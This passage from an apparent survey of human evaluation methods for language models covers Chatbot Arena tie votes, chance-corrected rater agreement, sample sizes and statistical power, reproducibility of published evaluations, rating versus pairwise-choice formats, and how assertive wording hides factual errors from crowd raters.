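Chatbot Arena voters can choose "both are bad" instead of picking one output. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on models that had stayed the same. For fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes across all the unchanged pairs showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred. Researchers lose this information if they treat "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, as Boubdir and colleagues did.

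Win rates and Elo points also measure how often raters prefer a model, not how much better it is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 50 and is otherwise as good as its rival. It loses that one comparison and half of the other 49, for a win rate of 49%. A chatbot that makes a small typo in every answer could easily do much worse. Fixed-scale ratings would record some of this difference in severity, if the raters recognised the advice as dangerous.

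If raters didn't notice any difference between two chatbots' answers, they would split their votes evenly. Xing points out that a 50–50 result can mean either that two outputs are equally good or that raters missed an important difference. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't settle which it is. The requester would have to give raters more time or better information, such as a checked list of the errors in each answer.

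## Agreement between raters and the number of judgments needed

Requesters often have several people judge the same item to pool their votes and check whether the raters agree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because people also agree by chance. Two raters who choose at random between two outputs will agree on about half the items.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the rest by the most it could have been:

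κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 forced choices, and each picks model A half the time. By chance alone, they would both pick A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick B in another 25%, so they would agree on 50%.

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

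Chance agreement rises when raters give one answer most of the time. If two raters each mark 90% of outputs as harmless, they will agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa is this low because most of the outputs were easy to agree on, and the raters often flagged different ones among the rest.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. In its basic form it also treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, although a weighted version penalises large gaps more. Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles any number of raters, even when different people judged different items, so it suits crowd jobs:

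α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between answers to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two answers in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference, and on a numerical scale usually squares the gap between the scores.

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Squared gap |
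|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| S | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In this example the average squared gap is 0.75, while two scores drawn from anywhere in the table have an average squared gap of 4.82. Alpha is 1 − 0.75/4.82 = 0.84. If every mismatch counted the same, the raters would disagree on 75% of outputs, compared with 82% expected by chance, and alpha would fall to 0.09. The value of 0.84 is more sensible because the raters clearly agree on which outputs are good.

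Raters seldom agree nearly that well when judging language models. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged answers to 720 prompts. Their weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings from 1 to 5 and 0.43 for pairwise choices that included strength of preference.

Pooled judgments can still be useful at such values. Suppose one output in every pair really is better, and each rater independently identifies it 82% of the time. Two raters will then agree on about 70% of pairs, which gives the kappa of 0.40 from the first example, but the majority vote of five raters will be correct on about 96% of pairs. The same kappa could also come from raters who want different things, and then there may be no right answer for the majority to find.

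### Why raters disagree

Low agreement has at least four common causes. Careless raters can be removed or given less weight, for example with MACE. Unclear instructions need rewriting. If two outputs are nearly identical, the requester can offer a tie option or accept that the models are close. Differences in raters' tastes need no correction. A kappa value doesn't show which cause is responsible, and Mei and colleagues warn that agreement figures reflect both subjectivity and faults in the task's design.

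Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two large sets of human preferences. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher score as a preference. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

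The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded what the raters might have disagreed about. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
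| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Raters could reasonably prefer either response to some prompts. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response, the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited.

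Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by the raters. Their method can't fully support this, because the two responses don't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. If a rater chose at random between the necklace answers, a researcher reading the pair afterwards would still attribute the disagreement to length. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removed many cases in which the outputs were nearly the same.

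Dsouza and Kovatchev compared how much two students disagreed when they judged the same items in two formats at different times. Items that split the students in one format seldom split them in the other. The correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was only 0.2, and the overlap between the two sets of most disputed items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But two answers are a very rough measure of how divisive an item is. The overlap might have been low even if the students had done the same task twice, and the comparison did not include such a repeat.

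Dropping the items with the largest disagreements also raised kappa to 0.70 or more. This was bound to happen, just as dropping the raters who agree least always raises agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking a rater the same question more than once helps to show whether disagreement between raters comes from differences in taste or from inconsistency. If raters nearly always repeat their own choices but often contradict one another, they probably have different tastes. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, differences in taste explain little of their disagreement.

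*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. People recruited through Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal details they had supplied. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for the 46 pairs in which they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 in which they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs, chance could explain the gap.

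Some of the other 32% may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. Still, the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

People this inconsistent can't be expected to agree closely with one another. If someone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, their choices in two sessions will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Two people with the same taste and the same inconsistency would also match 68% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if they chose each side equally often. That is close to the figure for HelpSteer2. Results from ten people judging other material can't show what caused the disagreement in that dataset, but inconsistency could account for much of what looks like a difference in taste.

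### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Many requesters combine raters' answers by majority vote. If five raters split three to two in favour of model A on every item, majority voting gives A a win rate of 100%, while counting every vote gives 60%. Readers could take the 100% to mean that A is better for everyone, when two users in five may prefer the other model.

Training on combined labels can also obscure disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts how highly raters will score a response, on HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its predicted scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed, 1.22 when they had disagreed, and 1.34 when they had strongly disagreed. The gap was almost as large for pairs that had divided raters as for pairs they had agreed on. A language model trained to score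 highly on this reward model would learn to satisfy one group of users even when another wanted something different.

Voting makes more sense when a question has a right answer, such as whether a response follows an instruction to use a table. Even then the majority can be wrong. If only one rater in five notices that a calculation is false, a majority vote will discard the most useful judgment. It is therefore better for requesters to publish the individual answers along with any verdict, because readers can't recover those answers from the verdict alone.

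### How many choices a comparison needs

A win rate from a sample will differ from the true one by luck. With *n* independent choices and a win rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

With 170 pairwise choices, the 95% margin of error on a model's win rate is about 7.5 percentage points. A model that wins 55% of them could plausibly have a true win rate from about 47.5% to 62.5%, so the result doesn't show which model people prefer. Halving the margin takes four times as many choices.

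Before collecting any data, a requester can work out the study's power. This is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To detect a true win rate *p* with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of choices needed is roughly

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

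| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

A study with 170 choices would detect a true win rate of 55% only about a quarter of the time. The observed win rate must reach about 57.5% to be significant, so any significant win for the better model would overstate its five-point margin over 50% by at least half.

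*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people will usually detect this preference, but a sample of 25 will detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the better system.

Power is harder to calculate for scale ratings, because it depends on how much outputs and raters vary. Card and colleagues recommend estimating it by simulation. The researcher assumes a difference between the models, generates thousands of simulated datasets with that difference, runs the planned statistical test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction. The simulated data must include good and bad outputs, harsh and lenient raters, and raters who respond to different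 aspects of quality, or the simulation will overestimate the study's power.

They estimated these variations from several large datasets and applied them to the designs that researchers were using. Among papers with Likert ratings at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing, 69% of the experiments used 100 or fewer items and 57% collected three ratings per item. With the variation found in most of the datasets, an experiment with three workers and 100 items could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, which is a very large gap between two competing models. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

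These simulations date from 2020 and use settings from a handful of tasks, so the exact thresholds won't fit every study. The arithmetic still applies, and small differences matter more now that the leading models are close in quality.

### Several raters on one item

The sample sizes in the table are for independent choices. A requester who collects 170 choices by showing 34 pairs to five raters each gets much less information than 170 independent choices would give, because raters tend to make the same choice when shown the same pair. If model A writes an unusually good answer to one prompt, all five raters may choose it. Their agreement helps confirm that A's answer to that prompt was better, but the requester still doesn't know how A does on other prompts.

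A standard correction divides the number of judgments by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of raters per item and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For forced choices that split evenly overall, ρ is the same as kappa. With five raters and a kappa of 0.40, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.40 = 2.6. The 170 choices are worth about 65 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 7.5 points to 12. More raters can't fix this. Even an unlimited number of people judging the same 34 pairs would be worth no more than 34 / 0.40 = 85 independent choices.

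High agreement makes each extra rater less useful, because if raters always agreed, the second would add nothing. For estimating a win rate, spending the money on new prompts with one rater each is usually better. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues needed fewer judgments overall with one rater per pair than with five.

Yet Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item. The two recommendations address different weaknesses. If the same three people rate everything, their habits affect every score, and adding items won't average them out. A crowd job can avoid both weaknesses by spreading many prompts over many people. It still needs some items judged by more than one rater, both to measure agreement and to estimate reliability as MACE does.

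### Choosing informative items

A requester with a fixed budget usually picks items at random. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested ways of choosing items that better distinguish between the models.

One method selects items on which an automatic metric gives the models very different scores. Another selects those on which the outputs differ most in meaning, as measured by a neural network. A third borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to find questions that separate strong students from weak ones. It predicts the score of a model with ability θ on item *x* as

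*c* / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the highest score anyone can expect on it, and *a* is how sharply the score rises with ability. The program estimates these values from automatic scores and selects items for which *a* × *b* is high, which are hard and separate the models well.

The researchers tried the methods on past human scores from the Conference on Machine Translation and checked how closely the ranking from each subset matched the ranking from all the items. Choosing items with varied outputs worked best. Overall, the methods needed about 70% as many human judgments as random selection to give an equally good ranking. At that rate, a study that would otherwise need 780 judgments would still need about 550. The methods based only on automatic scores did barely better than the range of results from random selection. Like the prompts that Boubdir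 and colleagues selected, the items chosen by these methods no longer represent ordinary use.

### Rerunning past evaluations

High agreement and a large sample don't guarantee that another team would get the same result, because the raters in one study may share a background or have received the same ambiguous instructions. Running the evaluation again with new raters tests this directly.

The ReproHum project set out to rerun published human evaluations but couldn't get full details for most of them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded papers without a new human evaluation and those whose evaluations would have been too expensive to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information for a rerun, so the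 team wrote to the authors and heard back about 39% of the papers. Many authors had since left a student post and hadn't kept the files. The team eventually had full details of at least one experiment from 15 papers, or 13%.

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to rerun and found flaws in five. Some published scores were wrong, and an attempt to randomise the order of items had failed. Some researchers had applied attention checks to only some of the participants and kept the earlier work of those who failed. In another case, researchers had used a preferred participant's answers instead of averaging everyone's. Belz and colleagues didn't name the studies because their aim was to show that such faults occur, not to embarrass anyone.

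*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, checked the first estimate on 20 other random papers and again found enough public information for only 5%. It also reviewed the few reruns that other teams had completed by then, none of which reproduced the original ranking of the systems on every criterion.

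ReproHum then began correcting and standardising the experiments instead of copying each original exactly, and asked two laboratories to run each one. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight of these reruns, covering six experiments. It measures the difference between scores with CV*, the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their average, adjusted for the small number of studies. It classes values up to about 10 as good, from 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor.

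| What raters did | Raters | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Chose which of two outputs was closer in meaning to the input | 120 per rerun | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
| Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Rated preservation of meaning from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
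| Ranked two summaries by overall quality | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Marked whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In the readability experiment, the new raters gave every system a lower score but ranked the systems in the same order. In the test of whether meaning was preserved, the system that came first in the original study with 90 points came last in the rerun with 46. The original test of scientific definitions showed a clear difference between the three systems, which disappeared in the rerun. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions in the original, and in 57%, 51% and 54% in the rerun.

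Across the project's reruns from 2023 to 2025, results tended to repeat better with more raters, fewer answer options and simpler questions. The average CV* was 16.35 when raters compared outputs and 23.06 when they scored outputs one at a time. The two least repeatable results came from tasks in which raters counted either faults or contradicted facts.

These patterns are suggestive at most, because nobody assigned the formats at random and several of the comparison studies had many more raters. CV* also favours some formats. It divides by the average score, measured from the bottom of the scale, so a small difference looks large when scores are low. In the ranking of two summaries, the average ranks differed between studies by only about 0.1 to 0.2, yet the mean CV* was 33.9. The same could happen with counts of rare faults. Checking whether studies put the systems in the same order is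 a fairer test, although the orders can easily match by chance when there are only two or three systems.

### What researchers report

Newer papers still seem to leave out details. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that a reader would need to judge or repeat the evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20.

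| Detail | Finding |
|---|---|
| Median number of raters, where reported | 3 |
| Median number of outputs or other samples judged, where reported | 170 |
| Papers that reported the number of raters | 77% |
| Papers that reported the number of samples | 85% |
| Papers that reported agreement between raters | 46% |
| Papers that reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
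| Papers that used a power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

The number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. Only about half of the papers included the instructions for raters, and 29% reported what the raters were paid. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement. About 30% explained how they handled disagreements, most often by majority vote. These figures probably overstate how well the papers reported their methods, since Mei and colleagues gave credit for even minimal information.

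The median of 170 samples can be enough for some studies. A study can detect a large difference with fewer, and one that looks for examples of a fault may not need a significance test. But without a power analysis, the researchers gave no reason to think their sample was large enough. Readers also can't easily tell whether a small lead is due to chance if the study doesn't report a confidence interval.

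These details are easy to misreport. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for other researchers, based on their own study. It gives the agreement between the people who coded the papers as 73% on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

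## Whether ratings and choices give the same answer

Researchers often justify pairwise choices by saying that comparing is easier and more reliable than rating. *Comparative Separation* (2026) treats this as settled and credits Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a 1927 theory of how people compare things. But *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes greater reliability as an assumption of the method. Several teams have tested this assumption by having people judge the same kind of material in both formats.

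### Agreement between raters

CrowdRAG-25 seems to support the claim strongly. The mean alpha for raw pairwise choices was 0.19, and it rose to 0.41 when Gienapp and colleagues removed the roughly 25% of raters with the lowest MACE scores. They also ran a small trial in which five workers rated each of 47 answers on four-point scales for the same seven criteria. After the same correction, alpha for the ratings was 0.21.

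The trial was much smaller than the main job. Its total cost implies about 15 completed questionnaires, so removing a quarter of the raters would have meant removing about four people. Gienapp and colleagues don't give the uncorrected figure for ratings, so it isn't clear whether the ratings started out worse or improved less with the correction.

A bigger problem is that the two alphas measure different things. Differences in harshness lower the alpha for ratings but can't affect the alpha for choices. Suppose one rater gives outputs A and B scores of 5 and 4, and a harsher rater gives them 3 and 2. Their scores differ by two points on each output, yet both raters prefer A. If one rater had given 4 and 3 and the other 3 and 4, their scores would differ by only one point on each output, but they would prefer different outputs.

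A fairer test converts each rater's scores into preferences and measures how well raters agree on those preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev did this with their 33 students, who had judged the same responses in both formats. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Kappa was 0.40 for the choices and 0.38 for the preferences inferred from ratings.

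Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with professional translators, using pairs of systems with similar quality scores on an automatic metric. In the one-at-a-time format, translators marked each error and its severity, and the researchers calculated a score from the marks. In the pairwise format, translators saw two translations and said which was better or that they were about the same. The same three translators judged each translation in both formats.

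In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues tested both formats on 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each type of painting, rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, the specialists compared the paintings in pairs.

| Raters and material | Agreement on choices | Agreement on preferences inferred from separate judgments |
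|---|---|---|
| Students, chatbot responses | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Translators, Chinese to English | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| Translators, English to German | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Specialists, paintings | 0.373 | 0.306 |

The three studies used different agreement statistics, so figures are comparable only within a row. Agreement was higher for choices in every comparison, but for text the difference was at most about 0.02, and even that could have other causes. For example, Song and colleagues' translators marked errors one translation at a time in 2023 and had more practice by the time they made their choices in 2024.

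The lead was larger for paintings, and it tended to be largest for the most subjective qualities. But the specialists always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues give more prominence to Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 to 1. W was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. Each specialist's ranking from choices used about 24 comparisons per painting, while the ranking from ratings used one score per painting. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgments.

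### Why the results conflict

Choosing instead of rating may help crowd workers more than it helps trained raters. The main evidence besides CrowdRAG-25 is *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021), in which 100 crowd workers judged how human-like an animated character's gestures were. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings on a five-point scale. Both studies compared scores with choices without converting the scores first, so some of the apparent benefit for crowd workers may come from differences in how harshly they rate.

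How ties are counted can change which format looks more reliable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev counted only identical answers as agreement, pairs of students agreed on 59% of choices and 54% of preferences inferred from ratings. When they also counted every case in which either student had no preference, agreement rose to 81% for choices and 86% for inferred preferences.

The number of ties depends partly on the scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found equal ratings on a seven-point scale in 41% of pairs, while raters who could choose "equal" did so in 31%. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with ties in about 7% of pairs for detailed error scores and 16% to 19% for choices. Small preferences don't show up on a coarse scale, while on a very fine one a stray mark can count as a preference.

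Raters agree less when outputs are similar, whatever the format. In CrowdRAG-25, about a fifth of the pairs had no majority answer on most of the seven questions. On these pairs, the crowd's mean alpha was −0.07, and experts who rechecked 30 of them reached only 0.03. Excluding these pairs raised the corrected alpha for choices from 0.41 to 0.48, but excluding disputed items always raises alpha.

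The benefit of pairwise choices may come from seeing two outputs together rather than from choosing between them. Song and colleagues also had translators mark errors in two translations side by side. This gave the highest agreement of their three formats, with an alpha of 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. When the same error appeared in both translations, the rate at which translators marked it in both rose from 27% to 67% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. RankME's results fit this explanation, since its raters gave numerical scores but saw several outputs at once.

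### The same pair judged both ways

Raters could agree with one another equally well in both formats and still favour different outputs in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev checked for this by comparing each student's choices with that student's own ratings. The choices and ratings matched 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either side. The researchers suggest that the two tasks may measure different things.

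That conclusion is too strong without a test of how often students give the same answer twice in a single format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who compared the same pair of answers twice preferred the same one only 68% of the time, so much of the mismatch could come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Changing the rater also made more difference than changing the format. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 between one student's answers in the two formats, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 between two students using the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev say that changing the format makes more difference, but their figures support this only after they drop the most disputed items.

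Bansal and colleagues found less agreement between ratings and choices. They collected both 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model.

| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

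The ratings and choices matched in only 40.6% of cases, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other did not. The lower-rated response was chosen in 14% of cases.

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people with a more lenient rule, which gives half credit when only one of two answers is "equal". By that rule, one rater's choices matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule gives a 63% match between the two formats in the table. Both figures are poor, since random answers in similar proportions would score about 55%. But people using the same format agreed no better than the two formats did, so there is little reason to blame the format for the disagreement.

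Bansal and colleagues also asked raters to explain some of their answers. In one case, raters comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while raters using a fixed scale marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters scored dense responses higher and focused more on accuracy when choosing between responses. It is therefore unwise to assume that raters consistently favour detail in either format.

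### Whether the models finish in the same order

Developers usually care more about the final ranking than about individual pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on texts from GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base. Four of the methods produce a ranking (five-point ratings, yes-or-no questions, pairwise choices and best-worst choices), while the other two collect spoken or written comments.

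All four methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last overall. Pairwise choices put Luminous second and Llama third, and the other three methods reversed that order. Only five people used each method, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The models also differed greatly in quality, and each was represented by one of its best texts and one of its worst. GPT-4 came first because both of its texts were decent, even though the other models' best texts often beat them.

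Song and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing closely matched systems. Choices and one-at-a-time error marking favoured the same system in nine of ten pairs. In the tenth, error marking showed a significant lead for one system, while choices showed a small lead for the other that could be due to chance. Choices showed a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs and error marking in six, although Song and colleagues conclude that plain choices are less sensitive to subtle differences.

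Bansal and colleagues report a case in which the format seemed to affect which of two programs looked better. They trained one program on ratings and the other on choices, used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. When people judged by choosing, the program trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. A win rate from 553 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, so the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to show that either program was better.

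These studies can't show which format is right when the two disagree. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests this by using texts built to have a known order of quality. The order from pairwise comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908, while scores based on a rubric, a detailed list of criteria, correlated with it at 0.150. The gap was smaller on a second measure, based on win rates (0.669 to 0.542). This is strong evidence against relying on that kind of rubric to rank outputs, but working through a rubric is very different from giving a quick score out of five.

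The average of several people's simple ratings can closely match reference scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated captions from 1 to 5 for relevance to images. Individuals used the scale quite differently, but their average scores had a correlation of 0.931 with the reference scores.

### Speed and effort

A single choice is often quicker than a single rating. In the gesture study, a page with one choice took about 25 seconds and a page with two ratings took 31. Raters could play both videos at once when choosing but not when rating, which may explain the difference. In CrowdRAG-25, each choice took about 14 seconds and each rating about 26, judging by the payments for the rating trial. In *JudgmentBench*, the median time was 1.92 minutes for comparisons and 4.73 minutes for rubrics.

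Pairwise choices can take much longer overall than ratings, even when each choice is quicker, because a few outputs make many pairs. Popp and colleagues used eight texts, which made 28 pairs. Participants spent about 2.2 minutes on each pair and 3.3 minutes on each text they rated, but the complete set took 61 minutes with choices and 26 with ratings. Three of the five people making pairwise choices found the process tedious or exhausting, and some began skimming.

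Zhao and colleagues' study shows that choices are more consistent than ratings per rater, but it doesn't show that they are more consistent per hour of work. For the paintings, the specialists spent about 108 hours choosing and seven hours rating. In the time spent choosing, the researchers could have collected ratings from about 75 specialists per type of painting instead of five. Average ratings from that many people might well have been more stable than the ranking from five people's choices.

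### Which format suits which question

To rank models of similar quality, a requester should generally show their outputs side by side and let raters choose, with a tie option. The gain in agreement is small, but raters don't need to share a scale, and Song and colleagues estimate that plain choices cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. If the requester also needs to know what went wrong, marking errors side by side is worth the extra work. With many models, the requester can first use ratings to find the best ones, leaving fewer pairs to compare.

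To check whether outputs meet a minimum standard, raters should judge each one separately, since a poor model can still win comparisons. A yes-or-no question is enough if the standard is a clear rule. Otherwise, Wolfert and colleagues recommend labelling every point on the scale and showing raters poor and excellent examples before they start.

Some decisions depend on how much better one output is than another, which win counts don't measure. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measured this by having people divide a fixed budget across prompts to show how much they would pay for the better response to each.

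To track change over time, a developer can have raters choose between the old and new models' outputs. These choices show whether the new model is better, but not whether it is good enough. Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats in a way that could help show both. They used choices to rank all the paintings, then placed that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale using a few paintings whose ratings the specialists largely agreed on. A developer could similarly keep some old outputs with agreed scores and have raters compare each new model's outputs with them.

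Zhao and colleagues didn't test this over several years. The old outputs would keep the scale fixed, but users can become harder to satisfy, as Chatbot Arena's voters did. The developer would still need new ratings to learn what users now consider good enough.

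## What raters miss in a short task

A rater with 100 seconds to compare two answers, as in CrowdRAG-25, can see at once which is longer, better laid out or more confidently worded, and can tell from a quick read which is more fluent. Correctness is much harder to judge, because the rater has to look up dates, open cited sources and usually run any code.

Paying raters per task discourages them from checking facts. If a comparison pays 30 cents and takes 90 seconds, a rater earns $12 an hour. Spending another minute on each comparison to look up one claim cuts that to $7.20. Planted test items rarely catch raters who skip the check, because a careful reader can spot the deliberately damaged text without looking anything up. Adding more raters doesn't help much, since they all have the same reason to skip it.

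### Overall scores and marked errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well overall scores reflect different kinds of error. Their prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions for Amazon listings, and answers to how-to questions from WikiHow. The 900 responses were outputs from four language models and the human-written text that came with each prompt.

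Workers recruited through Prolific saw two responses at a time. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, repetition, irrelevance, wrong formatting, refusing a reasonable request, acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.

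The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so this result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to them.

Raters may have noticed factual errors and not minded them, or they may not have noticed them. The marks for factual errors were also less reliable than those for refusals, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.94. If workers often mark the wrong responses, a regression will tend to underestimate how much raters care about the errors.

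Workers had little time to find errors. They earned 30 pence for scoring a pair and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical error check took less than three minutes, including answering 20 yes-or-no questions. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have checked more than one or two in that time.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading, and carelessness wasn't the main problem. But they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong or self-contradictory, even though answering a different prompt doesn't make a response either of those things. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect from workers'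 first impressions.

Looking for errors also changed the overall scores. Workers who answered the error questions before giving an overall score from 1 to 5 gave scores that matched the marked errors more closely than the other group's scores. A requester who wants raters to consider accuracy can therefore ask about it before asking for an overall score, though this only helps with errors the raters find.

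### How confident wording hides errors

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the style of responses from five models, 1,500 responses in all. Some instructions told the models to sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and persuasive. Others asked for short, simple words or for complex, technical language. Since style might also affect how many errors a model makes, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

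| Style of response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

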